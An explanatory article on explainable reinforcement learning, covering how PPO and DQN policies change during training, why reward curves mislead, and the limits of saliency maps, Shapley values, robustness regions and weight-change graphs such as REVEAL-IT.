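# Explaining how a reinforcement-learning agent's policy changes during training

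## What changes when a reinforcement-learning agent learns?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, which may be a video game, a simulated road or a conversation with a user. It receives a number, the reward, that scores how well it is doing. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, and learning means changing the network's numerical weights, often tens of thousands of times in a single run. Game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models have all been trained this way.

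Training produces a network whose behaviour nobody wrote down. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to explain that behaviour, including how and why one version of a policy turned into a later one during training. This work relies on a few standard concepts, which a small driving task can introduce.

### A driving agent

The task comes from HighwayEnv, a driving simulator in wide use among researchers. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, describe a version in which the agent controls one car on a four-lane highway with fifty other vehicles ahead. At each time step it picks one of five actions: move a lane to the left, move a lane to the right, speed up, slow down, or carry on as before. The state is the complete description of the road at that moment. The agent receives only an observation, which is a partial description: a table of 25 numbers giving the presence,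 position and velocity of its own car and of the four closest vehicles ahead. (Formulas in the field usually write $s$, for state, even where the agent has only an observation.)

The reward at each step is

$$r = -1\cdot[\text{collision}] + 0.4\,\tilde{v} + 0.1\,\tilde{\ell}$$

where $\tilde{v}$ rises from 0 at 20 metres per second to 1 at 30, and $\tilde{\ell}$ rises from 0 in the leftmost lane to 1 in the rightmost. A car in the right-hand lane therefore earns 0.5 per step at full speed and 0.1 at the lowest speed. A collision costs 1 and also ends the episode (one run of the task from start to finish), so the agent forfeits whatever it would have earned later.

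The agent's goal is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Algorithms usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$ for some $\gamma$ just below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 0.5 at every step forever gives a discounted return of 50, and a reward of 0.1 gives 10.

Returns vary with the traffic and the agent's random choices, so most algorithms work with averages. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a chapter of its introduction to the field, gives the usual definitions. The value $V(s)$ is the expected return if the agent starts in state $s$ and follows its policy. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$, which need not come from the policy, and follows the policy afterwards. The difference $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is the advantage of the action. Suppose the car is close behind a slower vehicle and the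 value of that state is 20. If changing lane has a Q-value of 24 and speeding up has a Q-value of 5, their advantages are +4 and −15. All these numbers depend on the policy. Once the agent has become better at overtaking, the same lane change in the same traffic has a different Q-value, because what follows it is different.

### From observation to action

In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on the same simulator, with fewer vehicles and without the lane term in the reward. Their small policy network passes the 25 numbers of the observation through two layers of 64 units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. A final layer produces five scores, one per action. The network has 6,016 weights, one per connection.

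The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all five exponentials. If the scores are 0 for each lane change, 1 for carrying on, 1 for slowing down and 2 for speeding up, the probabilities are about 7, 7, 18, 18 and 50 per cent, and the agent draws its action at random in those proportions. If training then raises the score for slowing down from 1 to 2, the probability of slowing down rises to 38 per cent, and that of speeding up drops from 50 to 38 per cent although its score has not changed. A change in the weights that feed one action can therefore change the probability of another.

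### One round of training

Training alternates between driving and revising the policy. In Hu and colleagues' setup, each round starts with 2,048 time steps of driving under the current policy. For each step, the program records the observation, the action, the reward, the probability the policy gave that action, and two estimates.

One of these is an estimate of the state's value, which comes from a second network that the algorithm trains alongside the policy. The other is the advantage estimate. Its basic ingredient is a comparison between what the value network predicted and what happened one step later:

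$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. If an agent in a state with a predicted value of 20 speeds up, earns a reward of 0.4 and reaches a state with a predicted value of 21, then $\delta = 0.4 + 0.99 \times 21 - 20 = 1.19$. The outcome was slightly better than predicted, and speeding up gets some of the credit. The full advantage estimate adds $\delta$ to the differences from later steps, which get progressively less weight. Because the value network is still learning, the estimate can have the wrong size or even the wrong sign.

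The algorithm then updates the weights. For each record, it computes the direction in which small weight changes would raise the probability of the recorded action and multiplies that direction by the advantage estimate. The update makes the action more likely in that state if the estimate is positive and less likely if it is negative. Hu and colleagues went through each round's records ten times in batches of 64, making 320 policy updates per round and 32,000 over the 100 rounds of the driving run. After each round, the algorithm discards the records and the agent collects new ones with the revised policy. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the policy at one moment. Even checkpoints from two successive rounds differ by the combined effect of 320 updates.

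### PPO and DQN

The algorithm in that example is proximal policy optimization, or PPO. Its distinctive part deals with a danger in using the same records many times. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that repeated steps on one batch of experience often led to "destructively large policy updates". Their remedy looks at the ratio $\rho$ between the probability that the new policy gives to a recorded action and the probability that the old policy gave to it. For each record, PPO maximises

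$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the advantage estimate and "clip" holds the ratio within the stated range. Take $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an old policy that sped up with probability 0.30. If the advantage estimate is positive, the record stops pushing once the probability reaches 0.36; if it is negative, the push stops at 0.24.

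Clipping had a large effect in the original PPO tests. Schulman and colleagues ran each variant three times on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. With no limit, the average was −0.39, in large part because the trained agent did far worse than a random one on one task. PPO remains a reference point for language models too. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, starts from the same clipped objective before proposing an alternative.

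Clipping does not strictly limit how far the policy can change. It removes the incentive to move an action's probability past the boundary, but updates from other records change the same weights and can still move it past. Clipping also applies only to action probabilities, so a large change in the weights can go unclipped if it barely alters the probabilities of the recorded actions.

A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates a Q-value for every action. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained this kind of network on seven video games. The agent took the action with the highest estimate, except on a fraction of steps when it acted at random. That fraction fell from 100% to 10% over the first million frames. Learning moved the estimate for a recorded action towards a target, which was the reward plus the discounted highest Q-value in the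 next state. The records came from a replay buffer, which held the most recent million frames, and each update used 32 records drawn from it at random. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the 2015 version of DQN added a target network. This is a frozen copy of the weights, refreshed from time to time, that computes the targets so that they do not shift at every step.

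These design choices affect what an explanation of policy change must cover. A PPO update uses only experience from the current round, whereas a DQN update may use experience collected under a much older policy. A DQN policy also changes in jumps. If the estimated values of speeding up and slowing down are 20.1 and 20.0, a tiny change in the weights can reverse the agent's choice. If they are 25 and 20, the weights may change considerably before the agent acts differently.

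### The policy produces its own training data

In supervised learning, a network trains on a fixed collection of examples, such as labelled photographs, and its mistakes don't change those examples. The driving agent trains on records of its own driving, so its next 2,048 records depend on how it currently drives.

Mnih and colleagues gave the example of an agent whose best action is to move left. Its training samples then come mostly from the left-hand side, and if the best action switches to the right, the samples switch too. They warned that such feedback could trap the network in a poor solution or make its weights diverge. On the highway, an agent that has learned to crawl along in the right-hand lane collects hardly any records of fast driving further left. Its low value estimate for fast driving may be correct, but it gathers little new evidence to test that estimate. A replay buffer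 reduces this effect by mixing in experience from many earlier policies, but doesn't remove it, since all those policies were the agent's own.

In supervised learning, a falling loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is an informative sign. OpenAI's *Part 3*, on policy optimisation, cautions that the loss in basic policy-gradient methods, which are closely related to PPO, does not measure performance. Its slope matches the slope of performance only at the current weights and for data from the current policy, so the match is lost after the first step. The loss on a given batch can then keep falling while the agent's driving collapses.

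The loop also makes it harder to identify what caused a change in the policy. A record changes the weights in its own round, and the changed policy then affects which records exist in later rounds. Hu and colleagues regard this second effect as very hard to measure, because actions are sampled at random and gradients cannot be computed through the sampling. They add that the errors from ignoring it may compound exponentially from round to round.

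### Three things "how did the policy change?" can mean

The driving agent might keep right at 20 metres per second at one checkpoint and overtake at 30 metres per second at a later one. Someone who asks how the policy changed may want to know any of three things.

One way to describe what changed is to list which weights moved. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones does this exactly, giving 6,016 differences, but those differences don't describe how the agent drives. Weights can even change without changing the policy. If two units in the same hidden layer are swapped, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, a connection-by-connection comparison will show many changes, but the network will compute exactly the same probabilities for every observation.

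One can also ask what the agent now does differently. To find out, one can compare the two versions' action probabilities on the same observations, or let both versions drive and watch them. The choice of situations matters a great deal, because the cautious policy rarely gets into the traffic that the fast one meets all the time. A large difference on a hand-picked observation may concern a situation that neither version ever reaches.

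The last is what caused the change. Possible causes include particular experiences, the reward formula, errors in the advantage estimates, and chance variation in the traffic. A causal answer is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, for instance that without a certain set of records the agent would still be driving slowly on the right. Neither a list of weight differences nor a video of the new driving style can establish that.

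### Why a reward curve answers none of them

Training runs are usually shown as a curve of average return against training time. Rachum and colleagues trained a PPO agent on their highway and split the return into its parts. During the first million time steps, the agent learned to slow down and keep right, and its survival score rose from 0.04 to 0.37. The score reached 0.85 by four million steps. After that, the agent learned to speed up and collided more often, but the extra reward for speed outweighed the penalties. Someone looking only at the total return would have seen a successful run and missed the increase in collisions. The explanation that speed rewards outweighed the penalties fits the reward formula well, but it is the researchers' interpretation of the curves, which they call simplified. They did not test it, for example by changing the speed reward and training again.

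Under the formula, even a safe policy and a dangerous one can have about the same expected return. On an endless road with $\gamma = 0.99$, a car that stays in the right-hand lane at 20 metres per second and never crashes has an expected return of 10. A car in the same lane at 30 metres per second, with a 3.7 per cent chance of crashing at each step, also has an expected return of about 10. Training could replace the first policy with the second while the curve stayed flat.

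Changes in the reward curve are also hard to interpret. Mnih and colleagues found their reward curves very noisy. On Seaquest and Breakout, average reward fluctuated as if learning were unsteady, while the network's predicted Q-values on a fixed set of states rose smoothly. They attributed the noise to the fact that small changes to the weights can greatly change which states the agent visits. A sudden rise in return may therefore follow from a very small change in the weights. The curve shows roughly when the rise happened, but not what the agent began to do differently or which experiences led to it.

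## How does explaining training differ from explaining one decision?

Most tools in explainable reinforcement learning explain a single decision. They take one policy, hold its weights fixed, and account for one action in one state. A training explanation instead describes what changed in a policy between checkpoints, and why. Researchers have also tried single-decision tools on policies that are still learning.

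### How to explain one action

Saliency maps suit agents that take images as input. To make one, a researcher blurs a small patch of a game screen, feeds the altered screen to the policy network, and measures how much the network's output scores change. Repeating this for every patch gives a heat map of the screen, with the strongest colours where blurring changed the scores most. Other versions hide whole objects or use gradients to calculate how sensitive the scores are to each pixel.

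Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players according to what each one contributes. To explain an action, one treats the features of the state as the players and the action's probability as the payoff. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a function $f(C)$. This is the average probability of the action when one knows only the features in the set $C$, and the average runs over the states that the policy visits and that match on those features. With $F$ as the full set of features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

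$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(C\cup\{i\})-f(C)\big]$$

We imagine learning the features' values one at a time, measure how much the probability changes when we learn feature $i$, and average that change over every possible order.

For example, a car might observe only its own speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. Suppose the average probability of slowing down is 0.20 if we know neither feature, 0.50 if we know only the gap, 0.30 if we know only the speed, and 0.80 if we know both. Learning the gap adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.40. The same calculation gives speed a value of 0.20. The two values add up to 0.60, the difference between the probability in this state and the overall average. The output is always one positive or negative number per feature. The popular tools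 SHAP and LIME also score features, by approximation. Exact calculation soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows. The 25 numbers that the highway agent observes have about 34 million subsets.

A counterfactual state is the closest state in which the policy would have acted differently, such as the same traffic with the vehicle ahead ten metres further away. Someone has to define "closest", for instance by deciding whether a change of ten metres in distance is bigger than a change of five metres per second in speed.

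### Why did the car slow down?

Suppose the trained driving agent comes up behind another vehicle and slows down. An explanation based on the features of the state might be that the gap contributed 0.40 to the probability of slowing down, the car's own speed contributed 0.20, and the car would not have slowed down if the gap had been ten metres wider. An explanation based on the history of training might be that the agent often crashed early on, soon after speeding up in close traffic, so the records of those actions had negative advantage estimates, and many updates together moved probability from speeding up to slowing down. Both explanations are invented, but the second fits the highway run of Rachum and colleagues, whose agent learned early on to slow down.

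These answers explain different contrasts. Five seconds earlier, the same car was driving steadily with the same weights, so the shrinking gap can explain why its behaviour changed, but the training history cannot. If an early checkpoint favours speeding up when given the same observation, the difference between the checkpoints must come from the weight changes and whatever produced them, because all 25 input numbers are identical.

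Rachum and colleagues draw on a principle from the philosopher Peter Lipton. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, one should cite a cause that is present in the history of the event and absent from the history of the alternative. Their example is a barn fire. Oxygen was necessary for the fire, but it does not explain why this barn burned and the neighbouring buildings did not, because they had oxygen too. A lit cigarette in the hay does explain the difference. Likewise, the question "Why did the car slow down?" is incomplete until someone specifies the alternative.

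A developer cannot tell from the feature answer whether the agent has braked for small gaps since the first hours of training, or learned to do so last week and lost some other behaviour in the process. The historical answer leaves out what set off the braking on this occasion, which could have been the gap, the lane or the speed. Both answers also leave out chance. The car may slow down even when the probability of doing so was only 18 per cent, and one can then explain that probability but not the outcome of the random draw.

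Methods that explain single decisions can reveal very little when a policy behaves the same way regardless of the state. If a driving agent at some checkpoint has learned to slow down with probability 0.9 in every state, knowing the features never changes that probability, so every Shapley value is zero. These values are correct, because nothing in the traffic accounts for the braking. But a developer would want to know why the car brakes everywhere, and that explanation has to come from training.

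Rachum and colleagues give a similar example, a music service that plays the same song in answer to 10 per cent of all requests. The song is a reasonable choice each time, but the service chooses it too often, and no explanation of a single request will reveal that.

### A training explanation can come after training

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) comes close to reducing the difference to timing, with one kind of explanation made after training and the other during it. It states that explanations based on the learning process generally need extra information or extra learning during training, "so we cannot generate them post-hoc". Its example is reward decomposition, in which a designer splits the reward into meaningful terms before training starts and the agent learns separate Q-values for each. For an agent driving on a highway, these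 Q-values would show that speeding up does well on the speed term and badly on the collision term.

Explaining training and explaining one decision don't always differ in timing. Anyone with saved checkpoints can compare them long after the run has ended, as *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) did with a simulated taxi. One can also freeze an agent halfway through training and explain a single action.

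Milani and colleagues are right that explaining training requires preparation. If a developer kept only the final policy, nobody can compare it with earlier ones without repeating the run. Saving the earlier policies takes little storage for a small agent. In the driving run of Hu and colleagues, saving one checkpoint per round would mean storing about 600,000 weights over 100 rounds. Tracing changes back to particular experiences also requires records of those experiences, and that run produced 204,800 of them.

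Rachum and colleagues distinguish the target of an explanation (the thing to be explained) from its source (the information used to explain it). An explanation of a single decision can use training history as its source. Hu and colleagues, for example, scored training records by their influence on the probability of one action in one state. When explaining training, the target is the change in the policy.

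### How surveys classify explanations of learning

Explanations of training have been hard to place in surveys of the field. Milani and colleagues sort 49 representative papers into three categories: "feature importance", which covers the immediate context of single actions; "policy-level", which covers long-term behaviour; and "learning process and MDP". A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard formal description of an environment's states, actions, transitions and rewards.

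The category covers less about learning than its name suggests. Of its 13 papers, seven explain actions through a model of the environment and four through parts of the reward. Only two identify influential training data. One records important states and links them to decisions of the learned policy. The other looks for data points whose removal would greatly change the estimated Q-values. Tracing a result back to data is useful, but neither paper explains how one checkpoint turned into the next.

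In *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) object that the categories overlap, because some methods that summarise a policy through its experiences also identify training points. Their own scheme sorts methods by whether they explain the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task, and has no category for methods that explain learning.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers published up to 2024. It classifies them by how they explain and by what they explain, which can be a policy, a sequence of interactions or an action. It has no separate category for explaining how a policy changes during training. Saulières also notes that researchers have not agreed on a standard taxonomy.

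Rachum and colleagues combined an earlier version of that survey, a later edition of the survey by Milani and colleagues, and a 2022 survey by Vouros. They arrived at five targets, with 328 entries in all.

| Target | Typical question | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | How does the agent make decisions in general? | 192 | 59% |
| Action | Why did it take this action at this step? | 105 | 32% |
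| Learning | Why did the policy evolve into what it is? | 17 | 5% |
| Trajectory | Which steps decided the outcome of this episode? | 11 | 3% |
| Objective | What is the agent trying to achieve? | 3 | 1% |

The 5 per cent for learning is a rough figure and could be too high or too low. Only Milani and colleagues' survey has a category that matches the row. If the later edition mixes its papers as the 2022 version did, many of the 17 are really about environments and rewards. But Saulières searched for papers with words like "explainable" and "interpretable", and a study of how networks change during training may use neither. Work from 2025 and 2026 is also missing. The imbalance is still too large for these problems to explain, because even if the true number were three times as high, there would be far fewer papers on learning than on finished policies.

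### What happened when researchers tested saliency maps

A training explanation built from tools for explaining single decisions inherits their weaknesses, and saliency maps are the best-documented case. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, in 11 of them, that used saliency maps as evidence. All 46 claims included the interpretation that the agent was focusing on the bright regions, and 40 also included a proposed explanation of its behaviour. Only three of the 46 came with additional experimental evidence.

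The researchers then tested three hypotheses of this kind. They used versions of two Atari games that let them edit the game state directly, for instance by moving an enemy, and then recomputed the maps.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Shifting the wall sideways cast doubt on a well-known account that agents learn to open a tunnel through the wall and aim for it. A map that lights up over the tunnel seems to support this account, but the bright area should then follow the tunnel when the wall shifts. It instead weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when the wall moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern.

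In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player's own character. Perhaps the agent was using the score to keep track of its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the display, reset it at intervals, filled it with random numbers, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, mostly because it died earlier, but the brightness over the score hardly changed. The display evidently affected how the agent played, but the maps didn't show how much.

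The last hypothesis was that enemies light up when they come close because the agent has learned to avoid them. In 1,000 recorded frames, one of the five enemies showed a modest correlation in the expected direction (−0.28). When the researchers moved the enemies, all the correlations were between −0.07 and 0.04, and none was statistically significant.

These tests covered two games and agents trained with a single algorithm. The Breakout test measured brightness, not where the agent sent the ball, so it shows that the map was poor evidence for the tunnel account but leaves open whether the agent aims at some tunnels. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means.

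Milani and colleagues later cited the study when they called for more reliable explanations and cautioned against plausible ones that have no basis in how the agent decides. Elashkin and Grumberg also cited it, and their method does not use heat maps.

The Amidar score test is the most worrying for anyone comparing checkpoints, because the agent's results changed a good deal while the maps stayed nearly the same. The test used one fixed policy with altered inputs, so it is not an exact parallel, but it suggests that two checkpoints could produce similar maps and still play very differently.

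### One decision at three checkpoints

Elashkin and Grumberg explain decisions in Taxi, a small simulated task in which a taxi must pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. Four factors describe each state: the taxi's two coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. The distance between two states is the difference in coordinates plus 1 for each other factor that differs.

The method starts from the state of interest and searches outwards, one unit of distance at a time, checking which action the policy chooses in each new state. It has two outputs. The robustness region is the set of states reachable through a chain of one-unit changes that never changes the action. The minimal counterfactuals are the nearest states where the policy chooses a different action. The search needs no access to the weights, and it involves no approximation because it queries the policy directly.

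The researchers applied it to three versions of a DQN agent: untrained, halfway through training and fully trained. In one state, the taxi is on the same square as its passenger, so the correct action is to pick the passenger up. The untrained policy drove the taxi north into a wall, and its robustness region contained 9 states that had little in common. Halfway through training, the policy chose the pickup, and the region contained 3 states that differed only in the destination, which is irrelevant to a pickup. Moving the taxi or the passenger by one unit now made the policy drive instead. The fully trained policy gave the same result.

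In another state, the taxi still had to drive to the passenger. The halfway policy wrongly sent the taxi north, and its region contained only that state, so any one-unit change altered the action. The final policy correctly sent the taxi south, and its region contained 125 states.

Elashkin and Grumberg conclude that regions shrink for actions that demand precision and grow for general navigation. This reading is sensible, but the two worked states only suggest the pattern and don't establish it. The size of a region also means little on its own, because judging which size is desirable requires knowing the task. In these examples, the region contained nine states for a useless action, three for a correct one, one for a mistake and 125 for another correct one.

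This is a more informative description of the change than a reward curve. It shows that between the untrained and halfway checkpoints the policy came to depend on the right facts about a pickup, but not exactly when this happened or which experiences caused it.

The method would be harder to apply to the highway because it assumes discrete factors and a policy that always picks the same action in a given state. Positions and speeds on the highway vary continuously, and a PPO agent samples its actions at random. One would have to round the positions and speeds and take the most probable action, and the regions could then depend on the rounding. Elashkin and Grumberg list the choice of factors and the computation needed to search large regions as limitations.

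### Explanations that train alongside the agent

Beechey and Şimşek follow the policy continuously instead of only at checkpoints. To avoid the heavy computation that exact Shapley values require, they train two additional neural networks. One receives a state with some of its features blanked out and estimates $f(C)$, the average for the remaining features. The other learns to output the Shapley values directly. Both networks learn from data, so in principle they can train alongside the agent on the same experience.

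The test used a tiny version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, in which a DQN agent has two guesses to find a two-letter code made of As and Bs. The game has only 53 states and 8 features, so the researchers could calculate the exact Shapley values and measure the error. In the main experiment, the explanation networks explained the agent's prediction of its own return rather than its choice of action. They received 1, 2, 10 or 50 updates for every policy update.

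The error was low at first, because an untrained agent's predictions do not depend on the features and there is nothing to attribute. It then rose steeply with 1 or 2 explanation updates per policy update, around when the agent's return was climbing fastest. Beechey and Şimşek interpret this to mean that the policy had changed while the explanation networks still described the old one. The error stayed relatively low throughout with 10 or 50 updates. Most of their other tests showed the same pattern. The exception was the explanation of actions in a seven-state grid world, where errors were small anyway and extra updates made little difference.

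A lagging explanation network is least accurate during a sudden improvement, which is when a developer most wants to know what changed. Feature scores that jump at that moment may reflect a real change in the agent, an error in the explanation, or both. Avoiding the lag takes computation. At 50 explanation updates per policy update, the 32,000 policy updates in Hu and colleagues' driving run would need 1.6 million explanation updates. Beechey and Şimşek expect the problem to be milder for algorithms such as PPO that usually change the policy in small steps, but the agent they tested was a DQN.

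Even exact Shapley values need care when compared over time. They can change for a state in which the policy has not changed, because $f(C)$ averages over the states that the current policy visits. Suppose the agent slows down with probability 0.80 in a certain state at two checkpoints, but its average probability of slowing down is 0.20 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.50 at the later one. The Shapley values for that state then add up to 0.60 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.30 at the later one. The sum falls because the agent drives differently in other states and meets different traffic.

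The method also runs on much larger problems. In a Mastermind game with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, training of the explanation networks converged in all ten runs. But nobody can compute the exact values for a game of that size, so the accuracy of those explanations is unknown.

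## How are a policy's weights drawn as a graph, and what can the drawing show?

Saliency maps, Shapley values and robustness regions all work by feeding inputs to a policy and examining its outputs. Another approach is to look at which of the network's weights changed. Even for the small driving agent, this gives a list of 6,016 differences, which nobody can make sense of, so some researchers have tried drawing them.

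### Units as dots, weights as lines

A node-link diagram shows a neural network as a graph. Each unit is a node, drawn as a dot, and each weight is a link, drawn as a line between the two units it connects. The dots of each layer form a row with the next layer above it, or a column with the next layer to its right. Colour can show how active a unit is, and line thickness can show the size of a weight.

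*An Interactive Node-Link Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Harley, 2015) describes an interactive drawing of a network for students of machine learning. The student draws a digit on a pad, a trained network classifies it, and the nodes change colour with their activity. If the student gradually turns a 1 into a 2, the output node for 1 fades while the node for 2 brightens.

A drawing that shows every weight soon becomes unreadable as the network grows. One of Harley's networks has layers of 784, 300, 100 and 10 units, which makes 266,200 lines, enough to fill the space between the layers. His program hides the lines until the user hovers over a node, and then shows only those that lead into it. This helps a student see how a network is built, but someone looking for the few weights that changed would have to hover over every node in turn.

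Harley wrote that a thorough test of the tool would be a randomised trial with students, which he left to future work. He instead measured how quickly the program responded.

### Subtracting one checkpoint from another

A weight-change graph has the same layout, but its lines show how much each weight changed between two checkpoints. A toy driving policy can show how to make one. Its inputs are the gap to the vehicle ahead and the car's speed, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Its two hidden units, H1 and H2, use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its two output units compute the scores for speeding up and slowing down that the softmax takes as input. For simplicity, the units have no biases (constants added to a unit's weighted sum).

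| Connection | Earlier weight | Later weight | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap → H1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Speed → H1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Gap → H2 | −0.4 | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| Speed → H2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| H1 → speed up | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| H1 → slow down | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| H2 → speed up | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| H2 → slow down | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

We draw the graph by placing the six nodes in three columns and taking each line's thickness from the last column of the table. Three lines disappear, two are thin, and the three thick ones all touch H2.

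How much this matters depends on the state. At full speed with a small gap (speed 1, gap 0.2), H2 is active, and the probability of slowing down rises from 39 to 67 per cent. At low speed on an open road (speed 0.3, gap 1), the weighted sum of H2 is negative at both checkpoints, so H2 outputs zero and its thick lines have no effect. The probability of slowing down then falls only from 20 to 18 per cent.

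Taking absolute values also discards the direction of each change. Suppose the two weights leaving H2 had moved as far the other way, to 1.4 for speeding up and −0.2 for slowing down. The graph would look the same, but at full speed with a small gap the probability of slowing down would have fallen from 39 to 16 per cent. The graph therefore can't distinguish an agent that learned to brake from one that learned to accelerate towards the car in front. Using different colours for increases and decreases would separate the two.

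### REVEAL-IT's drawing

The *REVEAL-IT* framework (Ao, Khan and colleagues, 2024) draws graphs like this for a much larger agent, trained in ALFWorld, a simulator of household chores. Some chores take a human expert more than 30 steps, so the agent practises on sub-tasks such as "open microwave 1". The actor, the part of the agent that chooses actions, has four fully connected layers of 64 units, with 12,288 connections between those layers alone.

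The drawing follows Harley's design, and Ao and colleagues list four goals for it that are almost word for word the same as his. One is to judge how well the network handles shifted and rotated input. This goal made sense for handwritten digits but is less obviously relevant to household chores.

The drawings show only eight of the 256 units, the connected ones whose weights changed the most, to avoid a solid mass of lines. Each row of the figure covers one sub-task and starts with three drawings from successive stages of training. In these, thicker lines show larger changes, and a separate trained model selects which changes to highlight. A fourth drawing marks in red the units that are active when the agent is evaluated on the sub-task. Orange boxes mark parts of the network that several sub-tasks share.

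Ao and colleagues observe that the thick lines move to different parts of the network along the rows, as training proceeds. Late in training, the units with large changes overlap more with the units that are active in evaluation. They take this as a sign that their selection model has learned how training relates to evaluation.

The paper compares the rows and finds more overlap between sub-tasks that call for similar abilities. "Open microwave 1" and "take apple 1 from microwave 1" share part of the network, which the paper attributes to the agent needing to know where the microwave is for both. Taking the apple also requires recognising and locating it, and that sub-task overlaps with "put apple 1 on sinkbasin 1", which involves the same apple.

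The overlap between changed and active units could have a more mundane explanation. When a ReLU unit outputs zero in some state, that state contributes no gradient to the unit's incoming or outgoing weights, because a tiny change in any of them would not change the network's output. Training on a sub-task therefore mostly changes the weights of units that were active at the time. The agent meets similar states in evaluation, and these activate similar units. Some overlap would appear even if most of the weight changes did not help the agent succeed, and it could grow simply because the states in training and evaluation become more alike.

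The microwave explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from the names of the sub-tasks. The sub-tasks could also share units because the agent sees much the same scene when it opens a microwave as when it takes an apple out of it, or because some units may be active in nearly every scene. If the shared units hold the microwave's location, disabling them should leave the agent unable to find the microwave but still able to do chores elsewhere. Ao and colleagues report no such test. They acknowledge in an appendix that drawing a policy network does not in itself reveal which part serves which ability, but they then claim that REVEAL-IT has confirmed such a mapping for the first time, citing the drawing as evidence.

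### Thick lines can be harmless and thin ones decisive

Consider a ReLU unit with one incoming weight of 2, one outgoing weight of 3 and a bias of zero. If the incoming weight becomes 4 and the outgoing weight becomes 1.5, the unit's contribution to the next layer is the same for every input $x$:

$$3\cdot\text{ReLU}(2x)=1.5\cdot\text{ReLU}(4x)$$

Both sides equal $6x$ when $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. The policy has not changed, but the weight-change graph would show lines of thickness 2 and 1.5, both thicker than any line in the toy example.

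*Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) explains that multiplying any ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, doesn't change the function the network computes. According to *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), tanh units allow only reversing the signs of all these weights and the bias, and units with smooth functions such as GELU allow no rescaling.

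Training alone is unlikely to produce this exact change, because a plain gradient step follows the slope of the objective, and the objective is flat in the direction of a rescaling. But common optimisers give each weight its own step size, and many training setups penalise large weights, so some drift in that direction is possible. The example therefore shows that thick lines can be meaningless for the policy, but not that they usually are.

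A simple fix is to rescale every ReLU unit before subtracting, so that its incoming weights have a total length of 1, and to adjust its outgoing weights to compensate. In the example, both versions then have an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 6, so the difference is zero. Ao and colleagues describe subtracting the weights without this rescaling.

The drawing can also hide a small weight change that alters what the agent does. Suppose that in some state the scores for speeding up and slowing down are 0.50 and 0.49, and that a hidden unit with an output of 1 feeds the score for slowing down. If the weight on that connection grows by 0.02, the score for slowing down becomes 0.51. An agent that always takes the action with the highest score will now slow down where it used to speed up. The line for this change would be a hundredth as thick as the line for the harmless change from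 2 to 4, and a drawing of the eight most-changed units would very probably leave it out.

For an agent that samples its actions, the same change has little effect, because it raises the probability of slowing down only from 49.8 to 50.2 per cent. So the importance of a line also depends on how the agent turns scores into actions. Near-ties can be common in agents that always take the top-scoring action, and researchers call rapid changes of preferred action across many states "policy churn".

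### Graphs from separate runs do not line up

Developers often train the same agent several times from different random starting weights. Looking for lines that are thick in every run's weight-change graph doesn't work, because units can swap places within a layer without changing the policy. The unit that reacts to small gaps could be number 5 in one run and number 40 in another. A layer of 64 units has about $10^{89}$ possible orderings, all of which compute the same function.

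Experiments outside reinforcement learning suggest that networks with very different weights can behave similarly. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018) followed a network through training from three random starting points. The weights began far apart and moved further apart, while the outputs followed a shared path for most of training and diverged only late. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), fifty models trained separately on a problem in number theory agreed with each other on 99.2 per cent of test predictions on average, despite having very different weights. Reinforcement-learning runs may well agree less, since each agent collects its own training data. But even if two agents behaved identically, their weight-change graphs could look unrelated.

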